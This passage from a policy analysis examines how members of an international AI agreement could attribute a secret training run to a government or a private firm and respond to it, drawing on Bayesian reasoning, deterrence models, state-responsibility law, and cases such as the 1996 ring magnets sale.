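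A guilty government can also report a violation. Suppose B had ordered the run and learned that an engineer was about to talk. It could raid the warehouse, announce the discovery and arrest a manager who had followed its instructions. B would then look innocent and the company solely responsible. Investigators should check whether B reported the run before it had reason to expect exposure, and whether it lets them question the manager without its own officials in the room.

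Punishing providers for failing to report also has a drawback. Those that feared blame would report every unusual customer, and the verification body could miss the important reports among thousands of trivial ones.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change an investigator's mind. The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that, before B responds to the discovery, the other members think there is a 0.2 chance that B directed the run, a 0.3 chance that it tolerated the run and a 0.5 chance that it was unaware. They send B a formal notice with the warehouse's address. For simplicity, assume B either ignores the notice or prosecutes the company.

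The members must estimate how likely each response would be under each explanation. They multiply each likelihood by the explanation's starting probability, then divide each product by the sum of the products so that the results add up to one. If B ignores the notice, the products are 0.18 for direction, 0.18 for toleration and 0.05 for ignorance, which add up to 0.41. Dividing 0.18 by 0.41 gives a probability of about 0.44 each for direction and toleration.

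| Explanation | Starting probability | Chance that B would ignore the notice | Probability if B ignores it | Chance that B would prosecute | Probability if B prosecutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B directed the run | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| B tolerated the run | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| B was unaware | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.9 | 0.76 |

If B ignores the notice, there is about an 88 per cent chance that it already knew about the run and either directed or tolerated it. B's inaction can therefore make it likely that B failed to prevent the run, but the chance that B directed it is still below 50 per cent. There is a 12 per cent chance that B was unaware of the run, but that would not excuse its inaction, because it would have a duty to halt the run from the day the notice arrived.

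The results depend heavily on the estimates. If B is poor and its ministries are chaotic, an unaware government might ignore a letter 40 per cent of the time. The probabilities after an ignored notice would then be about 0.32, 0.32 and 0.36, so the lack of a reply would be almost no help in judging B's guilt. A prosecution would be less reassuring if guilty governments often used scapegoats. If a government that had directed the run would prosecute somebody half the time, the probability that B directed it would be 0.15 after a prosecution, instead of 0.03.

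Starting probabilities can also mislead investigators. In 1998 hackers broke into US military computers while Washington was preparing for possible military action against Iraq. According to *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020), investigators initially blamed Iraq and traced the intrusion to Abu Dhabi, where the United States even sent a strike team. The hackers turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. Members of an AI agreement should write down their estimates before they know how the accused government will respond, which would make it harder for them to treat every response as confirmation of what they already believed.

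### When better detection weakens deterrence

Governments that want to cheat will adapt to the evidence that others can collect. Baliga and colleagues analyse this problem with a game between several potential attackers and one defender. They have hacking in mind, but an attack could also be a secret government-sponsored training run, with the other members of the agreement as the defender.

In the game, chance may give one attacker an opportunity, and that attacker decides whether to strike. The defender receives a signal, meaning all the available evidence about whether somebody attacked and who it was, and decides whom to retaliate against, if anyone. An attacker gains something by attacking and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it. The defender suffers a loss from any attack. It gains an amount *y* by punishing the guilty party and loses 1 − *y* by punishing an innocent one,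 so it retaliates only if the probability of guilt exceeds 1 − *y*. If *y* is 0.25, the defender must be more than 75 per cent sure.

The attackers affect one another only through the defender's suspicion. When one becomes more aggressive, the defender blames it for more of the attacks whose origin is unclear. The others then come under less suspicion, so they attack more often too. Despite this feedback, the game has only one equilibrium (a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing course alone), so the outcome is not arbitrary.

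Attackers can deliberately direct suspicion at another country. According to American officials, Russian military hackers used North Korean internet addresses when they attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. In a model by Baliga and colleagues, an attacker that can imitate others prefers to imitate those that are aggressive or whose attacks are easy to detect and identify. Under an AI agreement, a government might buy its chips through firms connected with a member the others already distrust.

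Four kinds of improvement in the defender's information always strengthen deterrence in the model:

- detecting more attacks, if the defender always identifies the culprit in the new cases;
- missing an attack entirely instead of detecting it but being too unsure of the culprit to retaliate;
- raising fewer false alarms;
- detecting more attacks without any change in how well the defender identifies culprits.

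Detecting more attacks can backfire if it makes the culprits harder to identify. In one example, Iran is the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers. Iran at first misses a third of Israeli attacks. It then learns to detect all of them, but the newly detected ones look like Saudi attacks. Iran is no longer sure enough to retaliate against apparent Saudi attacks, so Saudi Arabia attacks more. That makes apparent Israeli attacks harder to attribute as well, and Iran stops retaliating altogether. Israel had attacked at four-fifths of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at half, but both now attack at every opportunity.

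Power monitoring could have a similar effect under an AI agreement. If it revealed many more hidden clusters but not who was behind them, members might become less willing to act on any of them.

Seeking too much certainty can also backfire, even if there is only one suspect. The following example is one of the paper's, with an AI scenario added. Suppose satellites see a suspicious heat pattern three-quarters of the time when a government is running a secret project, and a quarter of the time when it is not. The government gains a third as much from cheating as it would lose if punished, and the other members punish only if they are at least 50 per cent sure. In equilibrium the government cheats a quarter of the time. A heat pattern is then equally likely to come from a guilty government or an innocent one, since 3/4 of 1/4 equals 1/4 of 3/4. The members punish two-thirds of the patterns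 they see, which is just enough to cancel the gain from cheating.

Now suppose the members recruit a source who can supply a signed order in a quarter of the guilty cases, all of which would previously have produced only a heat pattern. A heat pattern without an order now appears in half of the guilty cases and still in a quarter of the innocent ones. Because a guilty government might well have left an order, the members are more hesitant to punish when they have only the heat pattern. They punish in a third of those cases, and the government cheats a third of the time instead of a quarter, even though the members have strictly better information.

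The members could avoid this trap by announcing a policy in advance and keeping to it. When the defender in the model can commit to a policy, every attacker attacks less often. But the defender may do better to retaliate less when the attribution is especially ambiguous, and threatening more retaliation after every signal is not the best policy.

The model leaves out much of what matters in a dispute about private firms. Every party in it is either guilty or innocent, so it cannot represent a government that merely tolerates an attack. The defender also cannot ask for an inspection before deciding. The results are better read as a warning about particular investments in detection than as a prediction that better verification would fail.

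### Why a victim may stay silent

A government may know who is responsible and still decide not to say so. Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, explain this with a "blame game" in which an attacker decides whether to attack and the victim decides whether to blame it. Some attackers are vulnerable to blame, perhaps because they fear a counterattack or a diplomatic setback. Blaming an attacker that isn't vulnerable only makes the victim look weak. Some victims know which kind of attacker they face, while others have to guess.

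A victim that is unsure whether its attacker is vulnerable should blame it if the probability that it is vulnerable exceeds (*C* − *n*)/(*g* + *C*). Here *C* is the loss from blaming an attacker that is not vulnerable, *n* is the loss from doing nothing, and *g* is the gain from blaming an attacker that is vulnerable. Suppose *C* is 3 and both *n* and *g* are 1. The victim should then blame the attacker if it is more than 50 per cent sure. If public anger raises *n* to 2, the threshold falls to 25 per cent. A government may therefore accuse another on weaker evidence during a public outcry, so such accusations deserve more scrutiny.

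An attacker that is not vulnerable to blame always attacks, however good the victim's evidence is. A vulnerable attacker that expects to be blamed attacks only if it gains more from the attack than it loses from the blame. Better attribution alone therefore rarely deters anyone, and the victim must reduce the attacker's gain or increase its loss. For example, when Israel destroyed a nuclear facility that Syria was building, Syria did not immediately acknowledge the attack, let alone blame Israel. Edwards and colleagues think Syria knew who was responsible but had no good way to respond, so an accusation would only have shown its weakness.

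They also find a danger in states' unequal ability to identify attackers. A state that cannot tell who is attacking it is likely to become a victim, so it may attack first. Under an AI agreement, a member that could not check its rivals might start a secret project because it assumed they had one. A verification body that shared its findings with every member would reduce this risk, which is a reason not to rely on a few powerful intelligence agencies for evidence.

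The game also covers cases where a government is blamed for someone else's attack. In 2008, after the militant group Islamic Jihad fired rockets from Gaza, Israel said it would hold Hamas accountable because Hamas controlled the territory. Edwards and colleagues wrote in 2017 that Hamas had usually restrained the group, as the model predicts if Hamas stood to lose more than it gained. In October 2023, Hamas led an attack on Israel in which Islamic Jihad took part. Threatening a host works only while the host cares more about the threatened loss than about what the attack could achieve.

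### The most useful evidence in an AI case

Evidence is most useful if it would be common under one explanation and rare under the others. An ignored notice separates ignorance from guilt fairly well, but it is only one and a half times as likely if the government directed the violation as if it tolerated it. The table lists five kinds of evidence investigators could look for and what they might find under each explanation.

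| Evidence | If B directed the run | If B tolerated it | If B was unaware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | A ministry or state fund pays the company as the run reaches agreed stages | Individual officials receive bribes | All the money comes from private investors or customers |
| Energy supply | Officials arrange the connection or hide it from the records | The electricity company reports the load and nobody follows up | The company gives a believable false reason for the load |
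| Use of the model | State agencies receive a copy or regular access | Well-connected firms use it and officials do not object | Only the company and its customers use it |
| Whistleblowers | The security services silence them | Officials receive complaints and file them away | Officials protect them and pass on what they say |
| Response to notice | Officials warn the company and delay inspectors | Officials close the site quietly and charge nobody | Officials secure the site and open their records |

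Payments are the best evidence of direction. Suppose that, after B has ignored the notice, investigators find a transfer from a secret ministry budget to the company. They estimate that the chance of finding one is 50 per cent if B directed the company, 5 per cent if B tolerated its conduct and 2 per cent if B did not know of it. With these figures, which are also invented, the probability of direction would rise from 0.44 to 0.90. An ordinary loan from a state bank would raise it much less, because many innocent companies have one.

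Energy records are better evidence that a government knew about a project than that it directed it, and they are more useful for larger projects. The warehouse uses no more power than many factories, but 100,000 H100s would draw about 70 megawatts before cooling. Somebody would have to plan a connection of that size with the grid operator, and the plans would name the officials who approved it.

Investigators can use a finished model's access logs to help work out who wanted it. If the government's intelligence agency had an account from the first day, it probably knew about the training. If its access began months later, it may have bought or stolen a model it had no part in making. Investigators should therefore secure the logs early, before the company or the agency can delete them.

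People other than engineers could also report an official's role. Baker and colleagues list chip and energy suppliers, construction workers, and finance, procurement and legal staff among those who might know about an undeclared cluster. An accountant who processed the ministry's payments might know more about whether the state directed the work than anyone who worked on the model. Baker and colleagues warn that rewards could encourage false allegations, and suggest paying only for claims that others can confirm independently.

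How B treated such people before the discovery is usually better evidence than how it treats them afterwards, when the world is watching. If its police arrested an engineer a month after the engineer complained, investigators should find out who asked for the arrest, because a company can falsely accuse someone of stealing trade secrets without the government's help.

What happens in the hours after a notice can also be informative. If the members give the address only to B's justice minister, and the company starts deleting files that evening, the warning probably came from one of the few people who knew the address. The members would need inspectors nearby for such a test, because they could otherwise lose the evidence in the warehouse.

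Several findings may all depend on one source. If a single defector supplied the payment record, the minister's name and the story of the arrested engineer, an investigator who multiplied the three likelihoods would count the defector's honesty three times. The investigator should first look for evidence that does not depend on the defector, such as the bank's own copy of the transfer.

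## Responding when responsibility is uncertain

Members of an AI agreement may have to respond to a suspected violation before investigators have verified key evidence, such as a bank's record of a transfer. Which measures they may lawfully take depends on what they can prove about the accused government, though some require no proof about it.

### What each finding permits

If the members can prove that A's government directed the training run in B, A must end the breach and make full reparation for any injury the run caused. If they can prove only that B failed to prevent the run, B must start doing what it promised, such as inspecting large power users, and repair the harm its failure caused. The reparation B owes can be small; Serbia, for example, paid Bosnia no compensation for failing to prevent the genocide.

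If A refuses to comply, a wronged state may take countermeasures. A serious breach would probably wrong every member, because the International Law Commission treats disarmament treaties as ones in which each party's restraint depends on everybody else's. Suppose that another member, E, has promised landing rights to A's airlines in a separate treaty. Withdrawing them would normally break that promise, but E may do it to make A comply. Articles 49 to 53 of the ILC Articles set the conditions:

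- E may act only against the responsible state, and only to bring it back into compliance.
- E must first demand that A comply, announce what it plans to do and offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps to preserve its rights.
- The countermeasure must be in proportion to the injury and take account of the gravity of the breach.
- E may not use force or violate fundamental human rights.
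- E must stop when A complies, and should choose steps that it can reverse.

In 1997 the ICJ applied the proportionality rule to a dispute over a joint dam project on the Danube. Hungary had abandoned its half of the project, and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting 80 to 90 per cent of the water in the shared stretch of the river through its own power plant. The Court held that taking so much of a shared river was disproportionate, even though Hungary had broken the treaty first.

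The same rule limits what E may do to a government that only failed to prevent a breach. If B's inspectors missed the warehouse, E might withhold technical help it had promised B until the inspections improved, but it could not treat B as if B had trained the model.

According to the International Law Commission's commentary, a state that takes countermeasures on its own assessment is responsible if that assessment proves wrong. If E shuts out A's airlines and later evidence clears A, E has broken the aviation treaty and owes A reparation, even if it made an honest mistake.

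E also could not respond to A's run with a forbidden run of its own. Countermeasures excuse a breach only towards the responsible state, and E would be breaking its promise to all the other members too.

### Suspending the agreement

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) gives states a separate remedy for a "material breach", meaning an unjustified repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its purpose. A party to the treaty must have committed the breach, so a company's training run is not enough unless it is attributable to a state or shows that a state failed in its duty to prevent it.

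If a treaty has many parties, the others can agree unanimously to suspend or end it, either for the violator alone or for everyone. Any one of them can also suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position. The drafters wrote this second rule with disarmament treaties in mind, and an AI agreement would very likely qualify.

Suspending a treaty for material breach is a dangerous remedy in a case about a private firm, because whether a breach is material depends on how important the provision is, not on how badly the state violated it. If an agreement obliges members to prevent every forbidden run, one such run in a hidden warehouse could arguably let any member suspend its own limits.

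The Vienna Convention gives some procedural protection. A state that wants to suspend a treaty must notify the other parties and wait three months for objections, except in cases of special urgency. In May 1992 Hungary gave six days' notice that it was terminating the dam treaty because Czechoslovakia planned to divert the Danube. The ICJ held that the notice was premature, since Czechoslovakia did not divert the river until that October.

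In December 2018, the United States declared Russia in material breach of the treaty that banned land-based intermediate-range missiles and gave it 60 days to return to compliance. Russia denied the breach, the United States suspended its obligations in February 2019, and the treaty ended that August. The missile at issue belonged to Russia's armed forces, so attribution was never in dispute. If a private firm had caused the breach, an innocent government could have used those 60 days to correct it.

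Article 60 gives way to any rule on breach in the treaty itself, so the drafters of an AI agreement can replace it.

### Measures that need no finding

Without accusing another government of anything, a state can take unfriendly but lawful steps, known as retorsion, and enforce its own criminal law.

Indictments and sanctions on firms are the most familiar examples. The United States charged i-Soon's employees, and the EU later froze the company's assets without deciding what China's role had been. A member could respond to the company in the warehouse by charging its engineers, freezing its money and banning the member's own citizens from dealing with its owners.

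Supply cut-offs work faster than trials. The American rule of November 2026 on chips and rented computing power is not based on a finding that China or Malaysia broke an obligation. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, although the Commerce Department issued it. The affected government may still retaliate. China's commerce ministry threatened "countermeasures" within days, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, though it may not have meant the word in its legal sense.

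A state can lawfully cut off supplies without a finding of responsibility only if it has not promised to keep supplying. An AI agreement that guaranteed members access to chips would therefore need a clause letting them withhold chips from a suspect buyer.

Members can also ask the accused government for a joint investigation, which would do little harm to an innocent government. But a guilty government may propose one to gain time. In December 2014, after the FBI blamed North Korea for hacking Sony Pictures, North Korea offered to investigate the attack jointly with the United States. The United States refused, despite North Korea's threat of serious consequences if it did. Any request or offer should name the records and witnesses that each side will produce.

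An inspection right avoids that bargaining. Under Article X of the MIRI draft agreement, a state would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of a call from the Executive Council, the agreement's governing body. Until the inspectors arrive, officials from other members could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. But the council must approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory.

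### The ring magnets of 1996

In February 1996 the *Washington Times* reported that a Chinese company had sold about 5,000 ring magnets to A.Q. Khan's laboratory. The magnets fit the bearings at the top of a centrifuge, and the order was reportedly worth only $70,000. The seller was a subsidiary of the state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation. China had joined the NPT in 1992, so the treaty's limits on supplying enrichment equipment applied to it.

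American law required the government to cut off export financing for a country that had "willfully" helped another state obtain uncontrolled bomb material. Secretary of State Warren Christopher asked the Export-Import Bank, which finances American exports, to hold up new loans for deals in China while officials looked into the sale. The CIA's director, John Deutch, reportedly thought that Chinese officials at some level had probably approved the sale, but the economic departments said the proof was weak.

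On 10 May the State Department announced that it would not impose sanctions. It said that China's leaders had denied knowing about the sale and that it had no evidence of wilful help by the government. The next day China's foreign ministry declared that China would not assist nuclear facilities that were not under international inspection.

Defenders of the settlement can point out that China afterwards issued nuclear export regulations in September 1997, joined a group of supplier states that October and joined a stricter one in 2004. A general cut-off would have punished American exporters heavily over a very small sale and given Beijing less reason to change its rules.

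Critics can reply that the settlement excused the state. Neither the seller nor any official was penalized, and China never had to show who had approved the export. In October 1996 the press reported a CIA finding that the same company had sold Pakistan a special furnace and diagnostic equipment. The State Department did not conclude that this sale broke the May pledge, and it did not say publicly whether the sale came before the pledge.

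Washington also gave too much weight to the Chinese leaders' ignorance. If an official had approved the export, that approval would have been China's act whether or not the leaders knew. The test in the American statute was wilfulness, so US officials had reason to accept the denial and did not need to ask about negligence.

The pledge was worth having, but the United States could have obtained it and still penalised the company. Officials considered doing so but did not. That September, Congress amended the law to cover "persons" as well as countries, which made it easier to punish a firm without finding its government responsible.

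### What the AI proposals provide

Baker and colleagues list steps, in rising order of severity, that a verifier could take when the evidence is ambiguous. It could begin by asking for clarification, ideally through a standing commission of experts. It could then investigate particular organisations, sites or employees more closely, and later use more intrusive methods, up to having its staff read the accused party's code. In an extreme case it could demand that some or all of the accused party's AI clusters shut down while it investigated. Finally, the enforcing states could impose part of a penalty, or impose the whole penalty with some probability.

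The steps are sensible, but they assume that the accused party controls the activity. A shutdown shows that nobody is using the declared clusters for a violation, as Baker and colleagues recognise, but it would not affect the chips in the warehouse. The steps also include no rule for a private culprit whose government denies involvement.

One proposal is to use partial penalties to stop a state from spreading one large violation over several ambiguous ones. Suppose that state B arranges five forbidden training runs through five firms, and each leaves the other members 50 per cent sure that B was behind it. If they act only when 75 per cent sure, B faces no penalty. If they impose half the full penalty for each run, B faces two and a half full penalties in total.

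Under international law, a countermeasure against an innocent state is unlawful, however small. Partial penalties would therefore have to be retorsion or consequences that every member had accepted in the agreement. An honest government with five rogue firms would face the same penalties as B, which is a reason to limit them to measures such as extra inspections and the cost of closing the site.

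The MIRI draft has stricter deadlines. Under Article XI, a member that suspects another of violating the agreement notifies it. The accused state must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Scher and colleagues borrowed the procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days, and think even five may be too many. If the explanation doesn't resolve the concern, the Executive Council can investigate. On finding a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions" under Article XII.

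Article XI concerns "non-compliance by another Party", so it would apply to a company's actions only through the company's government. It sets no standard of proof and does not require the council to treat a state that ordered a run differently from one that failed to detect it, though the council could choose a milder measure for the second state.

Article XII covers private actors. A member could take Protective Actions on "credible evidence" that a "State or other actor" was developing superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or was about to. These actions include sabotage by hacking, seizure of chips and military strikes. The member would have to publish the action's purpose, its targets and the conditions for ending it, and the council would review the action afterwards.

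Because the target can be a private project, a member could strike the warehouse without showing that B was responsible for it. That is useful if B is protecting the company, but needlessly risky if B's police would have closed the site when asked. Members are supposed to try other means first unless time is short. The examples given are sanctions, restrictions on assets, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. They don't include asking the host government to act, which should come first.

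The legal basis for a strike is also doubtful. Countermeasures can never include force, so a strike would need the Security Council's authority, B's consent or a claim of self-defence. Members might be said to consent by joining the treaty, but a non-member would not. Article XII relies on a right of pre-emptive self-defence that many governments reject. The ICJ has also been reluctant to extend self-defence to attacks by private groups that no state sent.

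### A response ladder

An agreement could avoid much of this trouble by separating the decision to stop a forbidden run from the decision about whether a government was responsible. Members need to stop the run quickly, and they can do so without knowing whose it is. They can take longer to decide on responsibility. The table sets out one way to do this. Its percentages and deadlines are judgments that negotiators would have to test.

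| What the members believe | Legal route | Response | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something is unexplained, such as missing chips | Request for clarification | Ask questions, compare records, offer help | Reply within 24 hours |
| A forbidden run is probably under way (over 50 per cent) | Territorial state's duty to halt it | Cut the power, seal the site, admit inspectors | 24 hours |
| The run is almost certain (95 per cent), but the government's role is unclear | National law for the firm, a cure period for the state | Prosecute and sanction the firm, stop its supplies | 30 days, or 60 if the state accepts help |
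| The government had notice, or ordinary means of finding out, and did too little (about 80 per cent) | Responsibility for failing to prevent | Extra inspections, payment of costs, limits on new chips, modest countermeasures | Until the state corrects the failure |
| The government ordered, directed or adopted the run (95 per cent or more) | Attribution and material breach | Stronger countermeasures, loss of benefits under the agreement | After a ruling and a final 14-day demand |

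The cure period gives the accused state a chance to show by its conduct that it was not involved. It would have three duties:

- stop the activity within 24 hours, and keep it stopped;
- preserve the evidence from the first day, with observers present, and hand over bank, customs, electricity and access records within five days;
- investigate, report within 30 days, and let the verification body question suspects without the state's own officials in the room.

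The state should also surrender every copy of the model, including saved checkpoints that engineers could use to resume training elsewhere. None of these steps would count as an admission of responsibility.

Baker and colleagues note that rules can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as nuclear inspectors have done, or make it a violation in itself. Making it a violation is fairer, because members could respond to the refusal alone without guessing what the state was hiding.

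Even when a state is responsible for a violation, members should withhold benefits such as chips, shared research or a seat on the council before they suspend limits such as the cap on training runs. Lifting the cap would harm the members that had complied and might restart the race that the agreement was meant to stop.

### Testing it against two mistakes

Suppose first that B's government knew nothing and the company acted alone. The members send B the address, B's police cut the power that evening, and inspectors copy the files the next day. Within a month, B has charged the directors and explained how the chips got past its customs officers. The matter ends there unless the records show that B had ignored a warning.

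Without the ladder, each member could decide for itself that B had committed a material breach. If E suspended its limits, E's rival might do the same in response. The agreement could then collapse even though no government had wanted a forbidden model. The ladder prevents this by barring suspensions before a ruling. But it also requires nervous members to stay bound for weeks while B may be guilty, which they would accept only if they could see for themselves that the run had stopped.

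Even if B's intelligence service ordered the run, B could meet every deadline and offer the inspectors a scapegoat. China's handling of a huge theft of US government personnel records raised a similar doubt. In December 2015 its state news agency said an investigation had found the theft to be an ordinary crime, and China reportedly made arrests. American officials, who suspected the Chinese state, had little way to check whether it had arrested the right people.

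Several features would make this cheating harder. Inspectors could compare B's records with those of the foreign banks. B would lose the model and pay for the shutdown. If a second firm were caught on B's territory within, say, five years, B could move straight to the fourth row of the table unless it showed that it had fixed the weakness the first firm exploited.

A careful government might still get away with one violation if it copied a finished model before anyone found the warehouse. No response procedure can undo that. For readers who share Scher and colleagues' fear of a single superintelligence, this is a strong reason to spend more on finding chips early than on judging governments afterwards.

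### Less time to decide

American satellites spotted a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, and Washington said that it violated the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Moscow admitted the violation in 1989. The two governments had time to argue for six years because the radar took years to build and stood in plain view.

The company's 2,000 chips, running at 40 per cent of their rated speed, would pass the draft's cap of 10^24 operations after about 15 days. If a member gave notice under Article XI on the first day, B might take the full five days to reply, the council two more to order an inspection, and B another day to admit the inspectors. By then the company would have done more than half the computation the cap allows.

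Larger clusters could reach the cap before that procedure was finished. The 8,500 chips that $300 million might have bought in the Lui case would reach it in three and a half days, before B's explanation was due. A cluster of 100,000 chips would need about seven hours. The company in the warehouse could train two complete models of the size it wanted during the three months' notice required to suspend a treaty.

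Baker and colleagues observe that detecting a violation a few hours sooner may help little if officials then deliberate for days. The members should therefore agree on the first response in advance, so that credible evidence of a run triggers a power cut without a vote. A mistaken shutdown would cost an innocent data centre a day or two of income, which the agreement could reimburse.

Missing chips are an earlier warning sign, because smugglers need weeks to move servers and engineers need more weeks to assemble a cluster. Asking about an unexplained shipment may therefore be members' last chance to ask questions without time pressure.

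### The US–China incident channel

Rapid notice also requires someone to notify. Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal left out chip export controls. A complaint about smuggled servers would therefore have no obvious place in it.

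Trump and Xi then met in Washington but reached no formal AI agreement. The two governments announced a regular dialogue, with its next exchange in November, and a bilateral channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which match closely except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI".

There has been little visible progress since then. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that Bessent said on 10 November that the two countries had begun the dialogue and were setting up a direct channel for either side to warn the other promptly. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not identify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. China's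 account of the Shenzhen summit on 19 November promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that the channel is working.

In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. The balloon dispute of February 2023 supports their argument. China said the balloon crossing the United States was a civilian airship that had blown off course, while Washington called it a spy balloon and shot it down. The two countries had had a military hotline since 2008, but China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

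A working AI channel would let a government report that one of its companies had broken a limit, or that it suspected one of the other government's companies of doing so, without saying who was responsible. It would need named officers on duty at all hours and a short list of events that each side must report. The two governments should also agree that an alert takes effect when it arrives, so that neither can delay a deadline by leaving the call unanswered.
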